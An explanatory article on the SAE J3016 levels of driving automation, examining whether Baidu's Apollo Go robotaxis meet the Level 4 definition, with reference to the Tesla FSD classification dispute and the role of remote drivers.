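# SAE levels of driving automation and the meaning of Level 4 claims for Baidu Apollo

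## What the SAE levels are and how a system is given one

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go and describes its cars as Level 4. The number comes from SAE J3016, a document that sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a human does all the driving, and at Level 5 a system can drive anywhere that a typically skilled human reasonably could. The publisher, SAE International, is an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries.

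Under the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, a company that calls a car Level 4 is making two claims. The first is that a system of hardware and software does all the driving within certain operating conditions. The second is that when the system cannot continue, because something has broken or the car is about to leave those conditions, the system itself brings the car to a stable stop without needing a human to step in. The label does not indicate how often the car crashes, how large its territory is or whether any government has approved it. Most arguments over Baidu's use of the label are about a few terms that have narrower meanings in J3016 than in ordinary speech.

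### Where the levels came from

The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), came out on 16 January 2014 as an information report. A leaflet summarising it, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, lists the six levels under names that, apart from the word "driving", SAE still used in 2021. Later editions made mostly minor changes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) kept the names, numbers and distinctions, clarified what separates Levels 0 to 2, and used "operational design domain" in preference to the looser "driving mode" of 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) added terms, corrected a few errors and expanded the explanation of some points that readers had repeatedly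 misunderstood.

The 2021 edition, written jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, matters more for robotaxis. It clarifies the difference between Levels 3 and 4 and separates remote assistance (a distant person advises a system that goes on driving) from remote driving (a distant person steers or brakes). It also widens the definition of an "ADS-dedicated vehicle", which is roughly a car that a human never drives in normal service. Earlier editions reserved the term for Levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition also allows for a Level 3 car of this kind, provided that someone at a remote station stands ready to take over, so a car with an empty driver's seat is not necessarily Level 4.

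The newer edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* is dated 20 September 2026. According to its published scope, it keeps the six numbers and still defines the levels by who has which role in the driving, but it replaces the short names. Level 3, formerly "Conditional Driving Automation", is now described as automated driving within set conditions, where a human has to drive after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". Level 4, formerly "High Driving Automation", is also limited to set conditions, but "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The descriptors therefore still separate Levels 3 and 4 by whether a human has to drive once something has gone wrong. SAE warns that these descriptors are not the definitions and notes that the document is not a safety standard.

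ISO has not yet followed and still lists its *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to the 2021 SAE text. A project page with the same title from DIN, the German standards body, shows that work on a successor began in August 2023. For now, SAE and ISO share only the 2021 wording.

J3016, the SAE document that defines the levels, does not have the force of law by itself, but governments have used it. Heavy Duty Trucking called it the de facto global standard and noted that the US Department of Transportation used its six levels in the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. Barbara Wendling, then chair of the J3016 committee, said in SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021): "J3016 is a convention. It could be other than it is". She defended it as comprehensive and coherent, and said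 that without it people would lack the vocabulary even to argue about it.

### The terms behind the levels

The dynamic driving task, or DDT, is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six parts of it:

1. steering;
2. speeding up and slowing down;
3. monitoring the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond;
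4. carrying out the response;
5. planning manoeuvres, such as a lane change;
6. making the vehicle noticeable, with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

The DDT does not include decisions about whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who types an address into an app is not driving, and neither is a dispatcher who sends the car. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the entire DDT on a sustained basis. SAE uses this term only for Levels 3 to 5, so a motorway assistant that needs a watchful driver is a "driving automation system" but not an ADS. Because the two phrases are so similar, SAE asks people to use the abbreviation.

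The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer designed a system to work. It can include roads, places, speeds, weather, light, time of day and the presence of things like lane markings. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each feature has a single ODD, which can combine many variables, and works as designed only when all of them are within bounds. A car inside its mapped area is still outside its ODD if the rain is heavier than the ODD allows.

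Fallback is what happens when normal driving cannot continue. Two things call for it: a failure that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving, or an exit from the ODD. A human can respond in either of two ways, by driving on manually or by bringing the vehicle to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition. An ADS has only the second option. SAE defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. (The 2016 edition had merely "a condition", with no mention of stopping.)

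SAE treats driving, performing fallback and reaching a minimal risk condition as separate functions. A system might drive well for thousands of hours and still have no reliable way to get off the road when a computer fails. Level 3 relies on a fallback-ready user for this. That person must be qualified and able to operate the vehicle, either from the driver's seat or from a remote station, and must take over after an alert from the ADS or an obvious fault in the vehicle.

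### Five questions about a feature

SAE International assigns a level to a feature by asking five questions about it. A feature is one function of a driving automation system, such as adaptive cruise control or automated valet parking. The answers come from the manufacturer's design, and a road test cannot establish them.

To rank above Level 0, a feature must steer, control speed, or both on a sustained basis, responding to other vehicles or lane markings as they appear and continuing to operate when there is nothing to respond to. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Conventional cruise control does not qualify either, because it holds a set speed regardless of the car in front. A car with only features like these is at Level 0, however many it has.

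A driver assistance system that controls either steering or speed, but not both at the same time, is Level 1. Adaptive cruise control is one example, because it keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead but does not steer. A parking aid that turns the wheel while the driver works the pedals is another.

For a feature that controls both steering and speed, SAE's next test is whether it also does all of the watching and responding. If it cannot recognise or respond to some events, the driver has to supervise it, and the feature is Level 2. In the 2021 interview with SAE International, Wendling classed General Motors' Super Cruise as Level 2 even though drivers can take their hands off the wheel, because they must still watch for a car cutting in or an object falling from a truck. She also insisted that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus", a label that some suppliers had begun to use. A system is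 not an ADS if the person in the driver's seat has to keep paying attention in case it makes a mistake.

A feature that performs the whole DDT is Level 3, 4 or 5. The fourth question is whether the ADS also performs fallback. If it depends on a fallback-ready user for that, the feature is Level 3; otherwise it is Level 4 or 5.

The fifth question is whether the ODD is limited. An ADS that performs its own fallback is Level 4 if it works only under certain conditions and Level 5 if it has no such limits. SAE International allows a Level 5 car to pull over and wait out a flood or white-out snowstorm that a human couldn't drive through either, and allows its manufacturer to keep it out of Canada for legal reasons. A car is not Level 5 if its technology prevents it from driving on roads or in weather that an ordinary driver could manage.

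| Level and 2021 name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
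| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers serve as names and a higher one does not necessarily indicate better technology. Its example is the airport people mover. These vehicles have been Level 4 for decades because they run on a fixed course behind barriers, where little can go wrong. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is harder to build.

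### The line between Level 3 and Level 4

Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the fallback column of the table. At both levels, the ADS does all the driving within a limited ODD, and the person on board can stop watching the road. The boundary between them is less obvious than it looks in the table, because a Level 3 system may sometimes perform fallback on its own.

Wendling gave SAE International the example of a car that detects a fault and pulls onto the shoulder, if there is one. If the same fault occurs on a bridge without shoulders and the system cannot reach a minimal risk condition there, a human has to deal with it. The feature is therefore Level 3, even if such bridges make up a tiny part of its route. SAE International states explicitly in its 2021 text that a feature is not Level 4 if it can automatically reach a minimal risk condition in only some of the situations that require one.

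A Level 4 claim therefore means that the ADS can perform the fallback itself in every case within the ODD that calls for it. Level 3 covers everything short of that, from an ADS that always hands over to a human to one that nearly always brings the vehicle to a safe stop itself. SAE does not allow a more capable Level 3 feature to be called "partial" Level 4 or given a fractional level such as 3.5, because a fraction would leave people unsure whether they must be ready to take over.

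Because the claim covers only cases within the ODD, the manufacturer's choice of ODD affects how hard it is to meet. A company whose car cannot cope with the bridge could improve the car, or it could exclude bridges of that kind from the ODD, provided that the car can always stop safely, unaided, before it reaches one. Excluding them might qualify the feature as Level 4 without any improvement to its sensors or software. This is one reason SAE insists that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both its level and its ODD, which together it calls a usage specification.

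The rule that a Level 4 ADS performs the fallback in every case has an exception for rare, catastrophic failures. Level 4 fallback depends on an ADS that still works after the failure, which is why SAE's examples include backup power and spare computing modules. If a failure disables the ADS entirely, such as the loss of both main and backup power, the vehicle may still have a failure mitigation strategy that brings it to a controlled stop in its path without the ADS. SAE International treats this as separate from fallback. A car that can do no more than this after such a failure still qualifies as Level 4.

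The boundary also changes what the person on board must do. A fallback-ready user at Level 3 need not monitor the road but must be "receptive". SAE explains the difference with a fire alarm, which people notice when it goes off even if they weren't watching it. The user must likewise notice an alert from the ADS or an obvious mechanical fault, such as a burst tyre pulling the car to one side. The user need not notice missing glass in a door mirror, because that does not impair how the ADS drives.

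At Level 4 the same person is a passenger, and may sleep. A Level 4 motorway feature may still sound an alert as the motorway ends, so that the passenger can drive the rest of the way home. If the passenger sleeps through it, the ADS performs fallback and stops the car safely. Because the passenger does not have to respond, SAE does not regard this alert as a "request to intervene", a term that the 2021 edition confines to Level 3. SAE International's 2014 leaflet used the term more loosely, describing Level 4 as driving that continues even if a human fails to respond properly to a request to intervene.

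### One failure at three levels

Take a car travelling along a city street at 40 kilometres per hour when its forward radar fails. Assume that the remaining sensors cannot fully make up for the loss. (If they could, and the system went on driving reliably, the fault would not call for fallback at any level.)

At Level 2 the driver must act immediately. The driver has been watching the street all along, because the system never took over that part of the driving task. The feature may show a warning and switch itself off, or it may give no warning. Wendling told SAE International that Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong, and that this is why it uses a camera to check the driver's attention.

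If the feature is Level 3, the ADS has to detect the failure and issue a request to intervene. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds while slowing down, as in a very similar radar example from SAE International. According to Wendling, a system cannot sensibly hand over in the middle of an emergency, so it must handle anything urgent before the human takes charge. The fallback-ready user, who may have been reading, then becomes the driver and decides whether to keep driving manually or park. The same applies to a fallback-ready user at a remote station, who takes over through a wireless link. If the user does not respond, the car may have a failure mitigation strategy that stops it in its lane with the hazard lights on, but this precaution against the user's failure to respond does not make the feature Level 4.

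With a Level 4 feature, no person has to perform the fallback. The ADS might switch on the hazard lights, use its remaining sensing to reach the side of the street, park and summon help. If there is no free kerb, it might stop in its lane, which J3016 permits in some circumstances but which has become contentious with robotaxis. The passengers can simply wait for another car. Staff may later drive the vehicle to a depot, even remotely, without affecting its level, because the ADS has already completed the fallback alone.

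In this example, the Level 3 and Level 4 cars may look identical to a bystander. Both slow down and may end up beside the kerb with their lights flashing. They differ in whether a person had to put the car there, which a bystander cannot see, especially when that person is in a remote office.

### Levels belong to features

Strictly, an SAE level applies to the feature engaged at the time, not to the whole car, although people talk of a "Level 4 car". SAE International describes a single vehicle with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. All four may share sensors and code. The owner could use all these features on the way to work, with a stretch of Level 0 in between, going from driver to fallback-ready user to someone who walks away while the car parks itself. Calling this a Level 4 car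 because of its parking feature would be badly misleading on the motorway, where its assistant is only Level 2.

SAE treats the level of the feature and the level of the vehicle as effectively the same for ADS-dedicated vehicles, in which an ADS does the driving on every trip. One of its examples is a Level 4 vehicle that carries ride-hailing customers within a fixed area of a city. A robotaxi in driverless service comes close to this, so "Level 4 robotaxi" is a reasonable shorthand for a car whose ADS is engaged. But a usage specification combines a level with an ODD, and the level alone doesn't show where or when the car can drive itself. One company may use "Level 4" for a service on a few quiet streets in daylight, and another for one that covers most of a large city at any hour.

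## The case that Baidu's Level 4 claim is correct

Apollo Go carries paying passengers in cars that often have nobody in the driver's seat. SAE International bases a feature's level on what the manufacturer designed it to do, which makes Baidu's description of these cars as Level 4 easier to defend. Most of what outsiders can see of the service fits a Level 4 design.

### Apollo Go's cars and cities

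The current car is the RT6, the sixth generation of Baidu's driverless vehicles, unveiled in 2022. Its predecessor, the Apollo Moon of 2021, was an adapted electric car from the Chinese brand Arcfox, but Baidu designed the RT6 for driverless service from the outset, with a removable steering wheel. The RT6 has 38 sensors, including 12 cameras and eight lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses), and backup systems for computing, braking and steering.

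Backup systems matter more to the Level 4 claim than the number of sensors, because the fallback depends on those backups. Backup brakes are evidence of what the engineers intended, but they do not prove that the car will choose a sensible place to stop.

The RT6 is also cheap for a car of this kind. In 2024, Baidu announced a price of 204,600 yuan (about $30,000), 60% less than the previous generation cost, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on whether Apollo Go can repeat its Wuhan business across China.

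Baidu published its third-quarter 2026 results on 16 November. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in autonomous operation during the quarter, and more than 390 million in total by the end of October.

In its second-quarter results, Baidu (2026) counted over 350 million autonomous kilometres, of which over 240 million were "fully driverless". Nine months earlier, Baidu (2025) had put these totals at 240 million and 140 million. Taken at face value, these rounded figures mean that about nine in ten of the kilometres added in between were driverless. The figures come from Baidu's internal records, which nobody has audited.

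The number of rides has grown less steadily. Baidu (2026) reported 3.4 million driverless rides for the last quarter of 2025, with a weekly peak above 300,000, and by February 2026 the running total had passed 20 million. Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts the total in August at over 23 million. Apollo Go seems to have added roughly three million rides in half a year, fewer than in the last quarter of 2025 alone. The most likely reason is Wuhan, where the service stopped taking paying passengers after many of its cars halted at the end of March. The distance driven held up much better than the ride count, so kilometres are a poor measure of how many people the cars carry.

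Wuhan had been Baidu's robotaxi showcase. Apollo Go began charging for driverless rides there in August 2022, and three years later Baidu said its cars in the city were breaking even, though Huxiu points out that this counted only the direct costs of running each car. The robotaxi news in Baidu's third-quarter results omits Wuhan and features Shenzhen, where driverless orders rose by about 170% on the previous quarter. Baidu did not publish the size of its Shenzhen fleet, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from adding cars.

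The 30 cities are at very different stages, from a first road test to a paid service with no one in the driver's seat.

| Place | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Driverless paid service, growing quickly | 杨, November 2026 |
| Dubai | Driverless commercial service; fleet doubled in the third quarter | 杨, November 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi | Permits for driverless commercial service | Baidu, November 2025 |
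| Hong Kong | Driverless tests on Airport Island | 杨, November 2026 |
| London | Open-road tests with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft | 杨, November 2026 |
| Switzerland | Open-road tests with PostBus, a bus operator | Baidu, August 2026 |
| Wuhan | Road tests in one district before a phased return of paid service | Huxiu, November 2026 |

In November 2025 Baidu claimed "100% fully driverless operations" in every mainland Chinese city where it operated, including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Wuhan, Chengdu, Chongqing, Haikou and Sanya. The claim predates the Wuhan stoppage and does not necessarily describe all 30 cities today.

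### Baidu's wording

Baidu tends to use the term "Level 4" when describing its technology. In May 2024, for example, it presented Apollo ADFM, the AI model behind the RT6's driving, as the world's first foundation model for Level 4 driving. It does not mention a level in the robotaxi section of its August 2026 results, where it writes of "fully driverless commercial operations" in Dubai and calls Apollo Go an "autonomous ride-hailing service provider". These phrases and "Level 4" mean different things, though readers often treat them as equivalent.

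"Driverless" is the best supported of these terms. In J3016, SAE International uses "driverless operation" for an ADS-equipped vehicle on the road with no driver or fallback-ready user on board, whether or not it has passengers. A bystander can check most of this by looking through the window. But the term also covers a Level 3 car with a remote fallback-ready user, so using it does not establish Level 4.

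The word "fully" adds little to "driverless". Stanford CIS (2021), a post from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, made this point about Waymo, an American robotaxi company that had also adopted "fully driverless": "Perhaps 'fully' is the English language's new 'very.'" The post called the term questionable, though far more defensible than Tesla's "full self-driving".

SAE International advises against the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers have long used it for systems that make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Applied loosely to cars, it obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with people or equipment elsewhere for something important. If the vehicle does, SAE would rather call it "cooperative". This distinction matters for a service with its own support centres. SAE also objects to "robotic", because any automation technology could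 be called that, and says that a Level 4 car confined to one city centre should not be described as "fully automated". It recommends "Level 4 ADS-operated vehicle" instead.

Without the marketing terms, Baidu makes the fairly narrow claim that the ADS does both the driving and the fallback within the ODD. The "outstanding safety record" that Baidu attaches to its mileage is a separate claim, because a car's SAE level doesn't depend on its safety record. Level 4 also allows remote staff, provided that they neither drive nor perform the fallback.

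### The design-intent rule

The strongest support for Baidu is section 8.2 of J3016. Its heading states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International explains that it is not possible in practice to specify tests that would conclusively identify or verify the level of an ADS feature. The manufacturer usually assigns the level based on what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing.

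The SAE levels describe how a system and a person divide the work of driving, and watching a car does not always reveal that division. Suppose an examiner disables a sensor 50 times and the car parks itself each time. The feature could be Level 4, or it could be a Level 3 feature that manages most stops alone but relies on a person for the 51st, on a road with no shoulder. If somebody grabs the wheel during a trial, the examiner still doesn't know whether the design required it or the person was just nervous. Tests can make a Level 4 claim more or less believable, but they cannot cover every failure in every part of the ODD or show by themselves what the manufacturer expected people to do.

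SAE applies the same reasoning to people. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road is still the driver, though a negligent one. Someone who wrongly falls asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is still its fallback-ready user. In both cases the level depends on the role the design gives the person, even when the person fails to perform it.

For the same reason, a defect does not "automatically" change a feature's level. SAE gives the example of a feature designed for Level 5 that encounters a particular road it cannot handle. That alone does not make the feature Level 4. Likewise, if an Apollo Go car stops in a bad place, or fails to get out of the way when a computer breaks down, Baidu has a fault to fix and may have to answer to a regulator, but the incident alone does not make the car Level 3.

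One limit on this rule, however, is the word "automatically". Suppose Baidu learned from testing that its ADS could not stop safely in certain tunnels within the ODD, and so had a person ready to take over there. As with the bridge that has no shoulders, the feature would then be Level 3, whatever Baidu called it. Design intent in J3016 refers to the system the engineers built and the jobs they gave to people, not to the level the company hopes to reach.

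Section 8.2 also covers cars under test. A feature's level depends on its "production design intent", meaning what it is meant to do in regular use, even if the vehicle is a prototype. SAE says it is incorrect to classify a Level 4 design as Level 2 simply because a test driver must supervise it and intervene if necessary during road testing.

Baidu operates in 30 cities at different stages, so the same model of car, with the same software, might run with a safety operator behind the wheel in one city and with the seat empty in another. If the operator's presence determined the level, the level would change each time that person got out, even though the car had not changed. Under section 8.2, the car is Level 4 in both cities. Calling a test car "Level 4" therefore doesn't mean that its maker would yet trust it to drive without an operator.

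### The empty seat as evidence

If a level depends on intent, outsiders need a reason to believe a company's stated intent. The best reason to believe Baidu is that it has sold Apollo Go rides in cars with no one in the driver's seat.

A passenger in the back of an RT6 can neither supervise the car, as Level 2 requires, nor stand ready to take over, as Level 3 requires. The passenger may be asleep, may never have learned to drive, and has not been trained to respond when a sensor fails. Baidu cannot plausibly be relying on such a person for the fallback, so on a trip with only passengers aboard, nobody in the car is doing the human's job at Level 2 or Level 3. This would still be true if the car had a button or lever for passengers who want to stop. SAE discusses such controls for vehicles that people do not drive, and there the passenger only requests the stop and the ADS carries it out.

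The scale of the service strengthens the inference that Baidu intended the system to work without a driver. A company might stage a few empty-seat trips for publicity with a system that wasn't designed for that, but it is much harder to see why it would do so for over 240 million kilometres, with paying customers in cars that carry its name. Baidu also has a commercial reason to want a real Level 4 system. Huxiu describes a robotaxi business as growing in stages, from test permits to carrying passengers to driverless service, and argues that labour costs can fall noticeably only at the last stage. If each car still needed an attentive employee, the company would have spent a great deal of money on the technology and still have to pay one worker per car.

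An empty driver's seat does not show that the ADS is driving, because a person could be driving remotely. SAE warns against the word "unmanned" because people use it both for a vehicle that a remote driver operates and for one that an ADS operates with nobody on board able to drive. The two look the same from outside. The Level 4 claim therefore also requires that the system perform its own fallback and that Baidu's remote staff only advise it.

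### What people can learn from the label

Knowing a vehicle's level can be useful even if the level is only a statement of design. SAE International lists several purposes for the levels, including clarifying the role of any human driver and settling which vehicles a law or regulation is meant to cover. It also says that a level lets users and other interested parties know how the driving should be divided between person and system.

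The most important thing for a passenger to know is that a Level 4 car does not need them to do anything. A Level 2 car may have similar screens and also steer itself, but its driver must watch the road the whole time. Level 4 does not guarantee that the car will complete the journey. A car that parks after a fault and leaves its passengers several kilometres from home has still done what Level 4 requires.

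A city can use the Level 4 claim to work out which of its usual arrangements will fail when a car has no driver. Police officers cannot direct a driver with hand signals, and firefighters cannot ask one to move the car. Rules about drinking, tiredness or phone use apply to no one on board. The city can also expect the car, rather than its passengers, to keep within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, because SAE says that Level 3 and Level 4 features are designed to monitor their own ODD and prevent operation outside it, but the city has to ask Baidu what those conditions are.

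An insurer can use the level to identify whose performance matters in a crash. If a Level 2 feature was engaged, an investigator would ask whether the driver was paying attention. In a Level 4 car there is no driver's attention to examine, so the investigator would look at the ADS, the vehicle's maintenance and the company that deployed it. SAE levels do not determine legal liability, which depends on local law. SAE also says they do not rate how well a system performs, so an insurer would need the actual fleet's claims record to set premiums.

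These uses are modest but appropriate for a classification. Someone who knows that a vessel is a submarine knows that it is meant to dive and resurface, but would have to check its log to learn how often it has done so.

### Tesla and the choice of a level

One objection to letting the manufacturer's intent decide the level is that the manufacturer could announce whichever intent gives the more convenient level. Only the manufacturer fully knows its intent, and it may benefit from being in one level rather than another.

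In the best-known example, Tesla was accused of choosing a level that was too low. In 2020 it began letting selected customers in the United States try a test version of a feature that steers through city streets, part of a package sold as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). California's rules for companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads cover Levels 3 to 5, so if the new feature was Level 2, Tesla did not need a testing permit for its customers' cars.

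Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that it was Level 2. In a letter of December 2020, which Electrek describes, Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, wrote to Miguel Acosta, the head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch. Williams called the feature "City Streets" and expected its functions to remain "largely unchanged" in the full release to customers. According to Carscoops, which reported on the letter after the website PlainSite obtained it through a public records request, he also wrote that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system". (Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler driver assistance package.)

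Kelley Blue Book, the American car-buying guide, quotes the technical reasons, which included construction zones, bad weather, unmapped roads, large uncontrolled junctions and other vehicles behaving in complicated or hostile ways. In a follow-up, Tesla told the DMV that it did not expect any major improvement that would hand all of the driving over to the car, and that the feature "will continue to be" SAE Level 2.

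Electrek notes that the correspondence appeared to contradict Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who had been saying publicly that the FSD package would lead to a true Level 5 system by the end of the year.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argued in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) that Tesla had assigned FSD the wrong level. They relied on section 8.2, the same rule that helps Baidu. Tesla had said in its description of FSD that future use "without supervision" would depend on reliability far beyond that of human drivers and on regulatory approval. Widen and Koopman concluded that a car that will drive itself without supervision once it is reliable enough and regulators approve is a Level 4 design. If Tesla's customers were testing an early version of that design,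 their supervision did not make it Level 2, just as a safety operator does not make a robotaxi prototype Level 2.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as the feature. Tesla's letters described City Streets as customers would receive it in its full release, while Widen and Koopman considered where Tesla said the whole package was going. Tesla was right if City Streets was a finished driver assistance product that something else would later replace, but Widen and Koopman were right if it was an unfinished version of a system that needs no supervision. Software updates make these cases hard to tell apart because a new version arrives in the same car under the same name, and Tesla's sales text promised continuous upgrades of this sort.

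Tesla's list of difficult situations fits its answer that the feature is Level 2, since a Level 2 feature has such gaps by definition. But an early Level 4 prototype would have them too, which is why it would need a test driver. The conflict between Tesla's statements is more telling, because it is hard to reconcile telling a regulator that no significant enhancement is coming with telling buyers that the cars will improve until they need no supervision. Widen and Koopman had the better argument on this point, though it shows more about Tesla's inconsistency than about which of its statements reflected the engineering.

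Stanford CIS agreed with Tesla about FSD's level of automation. It said the cars still needed human drivers, and called the name FSD "very misleading" for that reason. But it asserted in the title of its post that California's testing rules do apply to FSD. A state can write rules that cover a product its maker is still developing into a driverless one, whatever level the maker assigns to the current version.

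Defenders of J3016 can reply that it is being held to too high a standard. SAE International states in section 8.1 that the document "imposes no requirements", and that a feature which does not meet the definition of Level 4 is not for that reason "non-compliant" or "unsafe". J3016 provides a vocabulary, and SAE issues no certificates under it. A company can misuse the vocabulary, but others can then use the same definitions to explain what is wrong, as Widen and Koopman did. Their case would have been much weaker without section 8.2, because anyone looking at Tesla's cars in 2021 would have seen drivers supervising them.

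This is a fair defence of J3016 but only partly answers the objection. Widen and Koopman could not take their argument to SAE, because SAE does not rule on individual products. The DMV determined whether the product's level had any consequences. A regulator that bases its permits on SAE levels without checking the level a manufacturer claims lets the company help decide whether the rules apply to it.

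The DMV initially chose not to regulate the test version of FSD as an autonomous vehicle. By January 2022 it was reconsidering, as Hawkins reported in *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos*. SlashGear's *California Demands Tesla Stop Calling Its Cars 'Self-Driving'* reports that in December 2025 the DMV found that Tesla's marketing did not match what its cars could do, because the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" could imply that they needed no driver. It demanded a change of wording and threatened Tesla's right to sell cars in the state. That finding was about what the names would lead buyers to believe. It did not settle whether the 2020 test version was a Level 2 product or a Level 4 prototype, and that dispute remains unresolved.

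Baidu's position differs from Tesla's in ways that mostly support its claim. Tesla benefited from calling its system Level 2, because that kept its customers' cars outside the testing rules. The cars would have had a driver in the seat at either level, so someone watching from the street could not have told a Level 2 product from a supervised Level 4 prototype. Baidu has claimed Level 4 and then run cars with no one on board to take over, so problems in traffic are more likely to expose a false claim.

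It is not certain that an RT6 can reach a safe stop on its own, because a remote worker could be stepping in. The most useful evidence would be Baidu's own instructions for when an RT6 has a fault and nobody at the support centre answers. If the car is designed to reach a safe stop anyway, throughout its ODD, the Level 4 label is correct. Baidu's results give distances and cities, but not those instructions.

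## The case that dependence on remote drivers would make it Level 3

Baidu has employees in a Wuhan support centre who can drive its robotaxis remotely. If a car needs one of them to get it out of danger, it is a Level 3 car, even though nobody sits in the driver's seat and Baidu calls it Level 4. Outsiders know roughly what these employees do, but not whether the cars depend on them.

### Advising a car and driving it

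SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless car so it can continue its trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of its examples, a Level 4 car reports that unannounced roadworks are blocking its way. A person sends it a new path around them, and the ADS drives that path. In another, the car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

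In both cases the person makes a judgement and the ADS does the driving. If a cyclist swerves onto the new path, the ADS has to detect the cyclist and brake. Remote assistance can include giving the ADS new goals or tasks, but choosing the passenger's destination is dispatching, even if the same employee does both jobs.

Remote driving means performing some or all of the driving or the fallback in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating. A remote driver can overrule the ADS. The driver need not be far away, and may be in the back seat, pressing a button on a key fob to park the car. A police officer who tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, because the ADS still decides how to respond. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because people use it inconsistently.

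### A driverless car at Level 3

The 2021 change allows a driverless Level 3 car only if the remote fallback-ready user notices the same alerts and faults that a user on board would, and begins the fallback "in (virtually) real time" over a wireless link. Someone at a desk cannot feel a burst tyre, so the car has to transmit that information in another form.

SAE's example is a Level 3 car that reaches a crash scene where emergency workers are rerouting traffic. The ADS issues a request to intervene, and the remote user becomes a remote driver and operates the car. The roadworks example is similar, since a remote person also helps the car past an obstruction that the ADS can't handle, but that car is Level 4. The remote person there only supplies a path, whereas the Level 3 design relies on the remote user to take over the driving.

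Section 8.1 of J3016 applies this to the kind of service Baidu might be running. SAE says a feature is Level 3, not Level 4, if it "occasionally relies on a remote fallback-ready user to perform the fallback". One such case in 10,000 trips would be enough, provided the design depends on the person, who doesn't merely happen to help. Being Level 3 would not by itself make the service unsafe, because a Level 3 robotaxi with quick and skilful remote drivers could have fewer crashes than a Level 4 robotaxi that stops in bad places.

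### Smith's argument

*Comparing Robotaxis*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, applies this argument to Baidu. Smith, whose work SAE cites in J3016, describes rides he took with Apollo Go in Wuhan and Waymo in San Francisco in early 2025. He sets out what would make Apollo Go Level 3 but does not assert that it is.

He writes that when the Apollo Go system needs help, a remote driver in the Wuhan centre uses vehicle-like controls to steer, brake and accelerate. In SAE's terms, this is remote driving. It does not by itself show that the system is Level 3, because a car that performs its own fallback can still have a remote driver for other purposes.

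Smith therefore asks what would happen if the remote driver failed to drive when the system prompted them. If the ADS is designed to reach a minimal risk condition on its own, Level 4 is correct. If the car would instead be in "an unreasonably dangerous trajectory or position" while waiting for the driver, Level 3 would arguably be more appropriate. Smith says he does not know which is true of Baidu's cars.

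His rides are suggestive but don't settle the question. In several episodes, he suspected a remote driver because of the traffic and because the car became more assertive while its steering wheel moved more gradually. On a congested freeway, one car got stuck between two streams of merging vehicles until, he suspects, a remote driver rescued it. Even if he was right, this shows only that the car needed a person to finish the trip, and a Level 4 car can need that kind of help. The car's waiting place is harder to reconcile with Level 4, because a gap between two merging streams is not obviously safe.

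Smith applies the same test to Waymo, although Waymo says its staff advise the car and do not drive it. If a Waymo car keeps moving safely while it waits for advice, or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description. A car without a remote driver isn't necessarily Level 4, because it can still get stuck somewhere dangerous.

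However, the Level 3 label would fit Baidu better than it fits Waymo. Level 3 assumes a fallback-ready user who can operate the vehicle. If nobody at Waymo can do that, a car that stalls in a bad place has no such user to wait for, and may be better described as a failed Level 4 design. Baidu has people who can take over, so a design that relied on them would closely match the definition of Level 3.

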